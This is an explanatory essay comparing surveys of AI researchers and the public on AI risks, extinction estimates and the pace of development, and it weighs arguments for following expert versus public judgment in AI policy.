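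The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help, but people may read about safety because they are already worried. His recruitment could also have strengthened the link. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of whom he found through an AI safety fellowship, and they were naturally both familiar with the concepts and concerned. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

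### What the public thinks

Only a few studies have asked experts and the public to estimate the same probabilities. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 120 machine learning authors and 400 US registered voters. Both groups used a slider from 0% to 100% to rate the likelihood of 18 harms "in the next decade or two", including "AI leads to human extinction". They also rated the impact of each harm.

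Voters considered the harms more likely and more damaging than experts did. They also gave a higher probability to the existential risks (extinction, the collapse of civilisation and an AI-run dystopia). Both groups ranked these risks as less likely than economic or ethical harms but worse if they happened.

Voters also tended to connect dangers that experts treated as more separate. For example, voters who thought AI-assisted terrorism likely often thought catastrophe likely too. They may have had a chain of events in mind, or a general mistrust of AI may have pushed up all their answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the voters were alarmist or the experts complacent. The expert sample is also weak because only 1.5% of the 8,000 researchers they emailed took part.

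The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel produced the opposite result for a smaller disaster. The institute asked participants for the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

This may be because the event becomes more likely as AI grows more capable and widespread, and the public usually expected less progress than the experts did in the panel's earlier rounds. The superforecasters don't doubt that AI will do serious damage, but such forecasters have given extinction a very low probability. Whether the public is more worried than experts therefore depends on which harm they are asked about, and perhaps on who joins a forecasting panel.

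Another poll asked US adults in 2023 for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The estimated median was 15% and the mean 26%. AI Impacts' first question covered a broader outcome and had no deadline, and researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A narrower outcome with a deadline should get a lower estimate, so the public's higher figures suggest real disagreement. But many people may pick a number like 15% to express unease rather than to give a considered estimate.

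Self-selected audiences can give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of AI Impacts' question to the audience at a Harvard University event. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%.

Most public polls ask about concern or use verbal labels for likelihood, and their results vary widely:

- In 2023, YouGov asked "How concerned, if at all, are you" about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". Of 20,810 US adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.
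- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, as Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.
- In September 2026, Common Dreams published the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described what was apparently the same result as about two-thirds seeing at least a moderate risk, which is a weaker claim.
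- Later that month, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

The jump from 27% to 73% within four months is probably due mostly to differences in wording, because someone can be concerned about a disaster they think unlikely. News may also have contributed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a dispute in early September after Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

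YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is a better guide to the trend. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

Who pays for a poll also matters. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute commission polls on AI and campaign for stricter controls on it. YouGov and Quinnipiac don't campaign on the issue, and neither does CBS News, which also polled Americans in September 2026.

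### How fast AI should develop

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Only 5% wanted "much slower" progress, while 16% wanted "much faster" progress.

The public now leans clearly towards slowing AI development. An October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, is titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

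The two sets of results are three years apart, and AI advanced a great deal in that time, so researchers who wanted faster progress in 2023 may no longer want it. The questions also differ, because thinking that AI is developing too fast isn't quite the same as choosing the speed that inspires the most optimism. Gruetzemacher and colleagues made a fairer comparison by asking both groups the same question in the same month, and found that voters were significantly more likely than experts to want AI development slowed or paused.

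Some insiders seem to have moved closer to the public. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter can't show what share of employees agree, because it counts only those who chose to sign, and people can want the means to slow down without wanting to slow down now. Finding out whether the gap over speed has narrowed would require a new survey of researchers.

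### One researcher who fits all the surveys

One survey finds experts hopeful, another finds that they take extinction seriously, and a third finds that few name it as their main worry. These findings are compatible, because one person can hold all three views. For example, a researcher might give high-level machine intelligence a 25% chance of having extremely good long-run effects, 40% good on balance, 15% neutral, 15% bad on balance and 5% extremely bad. She would then think a good outcome more than three times as likely as a bad one. Her main worry might be misinformation, because she sees it already happening.

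| Survey | Her answer | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2024 | AI will be good for the United States | 56% |
| Pew, 2024 | Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Good outcomes are likelier than bad ones | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | An extremely bad outcome is at least 5% likely | 58% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | False information deserves substantial or extreme concern | 86% |
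| University College London, 2024 | Benefits outweigh or balance risks | 87% |
| Bao, Calice and Brossard, 2025 | AI has high risks and high benefits | 41% |
| Field, 2025 | Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

She wouldn't be among the 3% of researchers who told University College London that existential risk was their main worry, or the 20% of Pew's experts who thought major harm to humans extremely or very likely. In Loakman and Lin's survey, she would be among the 54% of practitioners who didn't think AI was having a negative impact on society. Her 5% estimate is also within the uncertainty around the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament, and would have tied for the lowest answer among the AI safety leaders.

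Researchers are fairly often both hopeful and fearful about AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents were optimists, and 48% of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so about a third of all respondents did both. Headlines about optimistic researchers and headlines about researchers who fear extinction could therefore describe the same people.

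## Whether policy should defer to experts or follow public opinion

A government can know what experts and the public think about AI and still not know whose opinion to act on. One option is deference, which means adopting a group's judgment because of who holds it, without settling the question oneself. The case for deferring to AI experts has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Good AI policy depends on facts about what AI can do and what effects it will have.
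2. AI experts judge those facts better than the public does.
3. Therefore, AI policy should follow the experts' judgment.

The first premise is true, but policy also depends on what people value, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the facts alone. Outsiders can partly check the second premise.

### How outsiders can judge experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone who can't follow a technical argument could decide which experts to believe. He thought they could check whether other experts agree, whether the experts have a good track record, and whether they have interests that might bias them.

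AI experts agree about some things, such as the danger of false information, but their estimates of the probability of extinction range from near zero to near certainty. They also disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches human abilities in all areas) is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of researchers thought it was, while 24% disagreed. Goldman argues that agreement is good evidence only if the experts reached their views somewhat independently. AI researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so agreement among even a large majority of them is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

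Deferring to the experts who have thought most about the danger wouldn't settle the matter either. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues note that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions, but that people who are worried about it may also think about it more.

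Many experts also have a financial or professional interest in AI, and company researchers are less worried than academics about public fears and about how companies behave. That doesn't prove them wrong, but a government that consults mainly company experts will hear a more optimistic view than one that consults university experts.

### The record of the 2023 forecasts

Outsiders can often check predictions they couldn't have made themselves, which makes track records especially useful to them. Goldman gives the example of an eclipse. Most people can't calculate when one will happen, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day.

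The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Here are three of the forecasts:

| Task | Even chance by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans" | 2050 | Done, about 24 years early |
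| Routinely and autonomously devise and prove theorems good enough for top journals | 2045 | Probably close |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | Too early to judge |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying it set AI agents to work on all the unsolved Millennium problems and had this proof about 88 hours later.

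That closely matches the task in the survey, though how much the system relied on other people's work is disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI, and OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his and Alpöge's sessions with its software and got no answer.

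On 20 November Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Alpöge guided the search, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), so this proof fits the condition about human input less well than OpenAI's does.

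The date forecast for publishable theorems also looks far too late. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October 2026, although the survey's task also required AI to come up with the theorems itself.

A few misses in mathematics don't show that the researchers forecast badly in general. Giving an event an even chance by 2050 leaves some chance that it happens by 2026, and these two mathematical tasks are closely related. Forecasts from the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, did better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, with no consistent bias. But a commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* attributed this to luck, because researchers in 2022 said several milestones were five years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months.

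Other forecasters were surprised too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. After the first such solution, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another would follow by the end of 2026. There is no sign that the public would have done better, since it usually expects less progress than experts do. So although the researchers' errors are a reason to trust their forecasts less, they give no reason to trust the public's more.

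These errors are a better reason to widen the range around the same researchers' 5% estimate of extinction risk than to raise it. Researchers who underestimated the pace of AI may also have underestimated its danger, since the Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought catastrophe five times as likely if progress was rapid. But this inference is weak, because most of the extinction questions had no deadline, and being wrong about when AI can prove theorems is little evidence of whether very capable AI would be dangerous.

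Researchers' forecasts also vary with the wording of the question, which is another reason to doubt them. They put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but on machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues take such results as a sign that the forecasts are not an accurate guide, but maintain that researchers are among the people best placed to make educated guesses.

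### Whether extinction probabilities should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a credible probability needs a basis. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. That leaves personal judgment, which nobody can check against a record because the event is supposed to be rare and would happen only once. In their view, putting a number on such a judgment makes it look more precise than it is, and governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of such estimates.

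One reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk, because doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or can't be reduced. Another is that some policies are worthwhile across the range of estimates. Suppose a testing rule would cut the risk of extinction by one-hundredth. If the risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in 2022, the rule would save about 300,000 lives on average in a world of 8 billion people. If the risk is 5%, it would save about 4 million. A cheap rule would be worth having either way, so the government wouldn't need to know which estimate was right.

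Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the one-hundredth is as much a guess as the rest. They also think some safety measures could backfire; restricting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, might make society more fragile. Their objection is strongest against expensive or irreversible policies, such as a long pause in AI development, which might be justified if the risk is 5% but not if it is 0.38%. It is much weaker against measures that help people find out how large the risk is, such as independent testing and accident reporting.

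### The case for following the public

Even with perfect forecasts, a government would still have to decide how much risk to accept. A surgeon may know the odds of an operation far better than the patient does, but the patient decides whether to have it, because the patient bears the risk and has to weigh it against the benefit. Most people can't individually opt out of AI's effects, so on this view they should decide together.

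The philosopher David Estlund makes a related objection to rule by experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this gives them a right to rule, calling the step from "expert" to "boss" a fallacy. He argues that political power needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and that reasonable people disagree about who is wise.

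Estlund's argument is compatible with voters choosing to rely on experts. Elected legislatures already let specialist agencies decide which medicines are safe enough to sell, and can take that power back. The argument also doesn't imply that governments should obey opinion polls, which are not a democratic procedure in the way an election is.

Polls are also a poor guide to policy if people have barely thought about the question. In a 1970s experiment, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, the share who appear to fear extinction from AI depends heavily on how the question is worded, and a fifth of the public told Pew they were not sure whether regulation would go too far or not far enough.

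These are good reasons to distrust exact percentages, but several apply to experts too. Researchers' forecasts also change with question wording, and 16% of the experts Pew surveyed were unsure about regulation. The general direction of opinion is fairly reliable when polls with different wording and sponsors lean the same way, as they do on whether the public is uneasy about AI.

Some writers would give knowledgeable people more influence. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan compared the beliefs of economists and the public, and estimated statistically what the public would think if it had economists' training but kept its own income, politics and other traits. He concluded that voters make systematic errors, including a tendency to see labour-saving as a loss rather than a gain. His argument could extend to public fears of AI taking jobs. However, economists'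 confidence rests largely on past technologies that replaced some tasks and left people plenty of others. It may not carry over to machines that can do nearly everything.

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. He considers giving more votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge. Critics object that such a test would give more power to groups that are already advantaged. Among AI experts, for instance, men far outnumber women and are far more optimistic about AI. Brennan responds by proposing another system, in which everyone votes and takes the test, and statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if well informed.

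Somebody would still have to choose the test, and for AI that choice could decide the result. Going by Field's survey of experts, a test on AI safety concepts would favour people who are worried about AI, while a test on building AI systems would slightly favour those who aren't.

### Whether public fear is an error or a value judgment

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that people often misjudge risks because vivid examples come easily to mind and strong emotions make them neglect probability. He wanted governments to correct for this by having experts weigh costs and benefits. Dan Kahan and colleagues, including Slovic, objected in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that people's sense of danger reflects their idea of a good society. Someone who prizes free markets, for example, may play down environmental risks because taking them seriously would justify restrictions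 on business. If so, experts who dismiss a fear as a mistake may be overriding the values behind it without noticing.

Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that values often lead people to false beliefs about facts, and that a democracy should respond to its citizens' values without acting on their mistakes.

Both accounts fit part of the evidence about AI. The belief that AI will reduce the number of jobs, which is more common among the public than among experts, is a forecast that could be wrong. But people may also be concerned about who loses their job, or about losing work that gives their life meaning, and a forecast of the total number of jobs wouldn't resolve those concerns. One way to distinguish them from worries about facts is to ask whether people would still object if the forecast were favourable. A worker who stopped worrying after learning that displaced workers soon found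 equally good jobs was worried about a fact.

Much of the concern about human connection would probably survive this test. Researchers can study whether chatbots make people see their friends less. But whether a chatbot that relieves loneliness is an acceptable substitute for a friend is not a factual question, and knowing how to build chatbots gives a researcher no special authority on it.

Kahan's theory also predicts that political groups will come to disagree about the facts. In 2023 local officials from both US parties had similar expectations of AI's risks, which counts against the theory. But since then liberals have become more worried about AI ending humanity while conservatives have not, so this disagreement may be emerging.

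### Combining public and expert judgment

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) that citizens should choose society's aims and experts should advise on how to achieve them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something similar. In 1986 it adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident, and engineers estimate whether plants meet it.

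This arrangement is harder to apply to AI. Engineers can estimate the chance that a reactor's cooling system will fail, but nobody can yet calculate whether an AI model stays within a given limit on the risk of catastrophe. Aims and means also overlap, because people may object to constant surveillance even if it effectively prevents misuse. Citizens also need a way to tell whether experts are serving the aims they were given. Christiano argues that politicians, journalists and advocacy groups often understand enough of the experts' work to challenge it. For AI, such challenges require companies to let outsiders see what they are doing.

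Citizens' panels are another way to combine expert knowledge with public opinion. Ordinary people, ideally chosen by lot, hear evidence and deliberate before giving a view. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors had to choose between more accurate AI systems and ones that could better explain their decisions. For medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, they preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much. A simple poll on whether AI systems should explain their decisions would not have shown this difference.

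Deliberation can also change people's minds. In October 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta, which develops AI, brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. Participants became more favourable towards AI, and by the end most of those in each country thought its impact had been positive.

By contrast, estimates of AI risk rose among the audience at the Harvard University event in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes and then answered questions and counterarguments for most of an hour. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the 15 people who had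 known little about the topic, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

This is weak evidence about the public, because the audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming premise, and Soares co-wrote the study. Still, it suggests that newcomers' estimates can shift a lot in about an hour. What people hear may matter as much as whether they deliberate, so whoever picks a panel's speakers has considerable influence over its conclusions.

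### Who makes these arguments about AI

Campaigners for tighter controls often appeal to both experts and the public. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The institute also published a poll in which 64% of US adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe, or should never be developed. Requiring the consent of both groups avoids choosing between them, but it also lets either block development indefinitely.

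O'Donovan and colleagues want less speculation about future risks and more dialogue between researchers and the public about harms that already concern both. They note that such dialogue may become harder as research moves into companies, which have reasons to keep it secret.

Company leaders have also proposed rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to suit itself, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

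Goldman's test supports some suspicion, since Anthropic could benefit from rules that its competitors find harder to meet. But an interested party can still propose a good rule, so it is better to judge a rule by whom it would burden and whether people without the same interest support it. Most academics and most of the public also fear that regulation will not go far enough, so company strategy can't fully explain the general demand for rules, although it might explain the details of a particular bill.

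Elected officials have to choose among all these advisers, and many feel unready to. Hatz and colleagues surveyed local US officials in 2022 and 2023 and found that, across both surveys, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI and 30% felt adequately informed. By 2023 their outlook was closer to the public's than to the experts'. That year, 55% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative and 22% expected it to be positive. Support for government regulation rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, with the largest increase among Republicans.

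The officials' views were also more specific than those recorded in most polls of the public. About 80% favoured stricter data privacy rules, 76% favoured retraining for workers, and 72% favoured regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, but 58% opposed a universal basic income. These are local politicians' views from 2022 and 2023, so they are only a rough guide to what Congress would support now.

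### When it matters whom to follow

On some questions a government doesn't need to choose between experts and the public. Both groups worry about false information and biased decisions, and both are more afraid of too little regulation than too much. A government that acted on these concerns would still have to decide which rules would work.

The choice matters more for jobs, human connection and the speed of AI development. Experts who study the particular question deserve more weight on disagreements about facts, such as which occupations AI can take over, but the public has the stronger claim on which losses are acceptable. AI researchers are not necessarily the relevant experts, and a labour economist may know more about what happens to workers who lose their jobs.

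How fast AI should develop is partly a factual question and partly a question of values. Researchers can estimate what a slowdown would delay and which dangers it would give people time to address, but they can't determine how long a patient should wait for a new treatment so that everyone faces a smaller risk of catastrophe.
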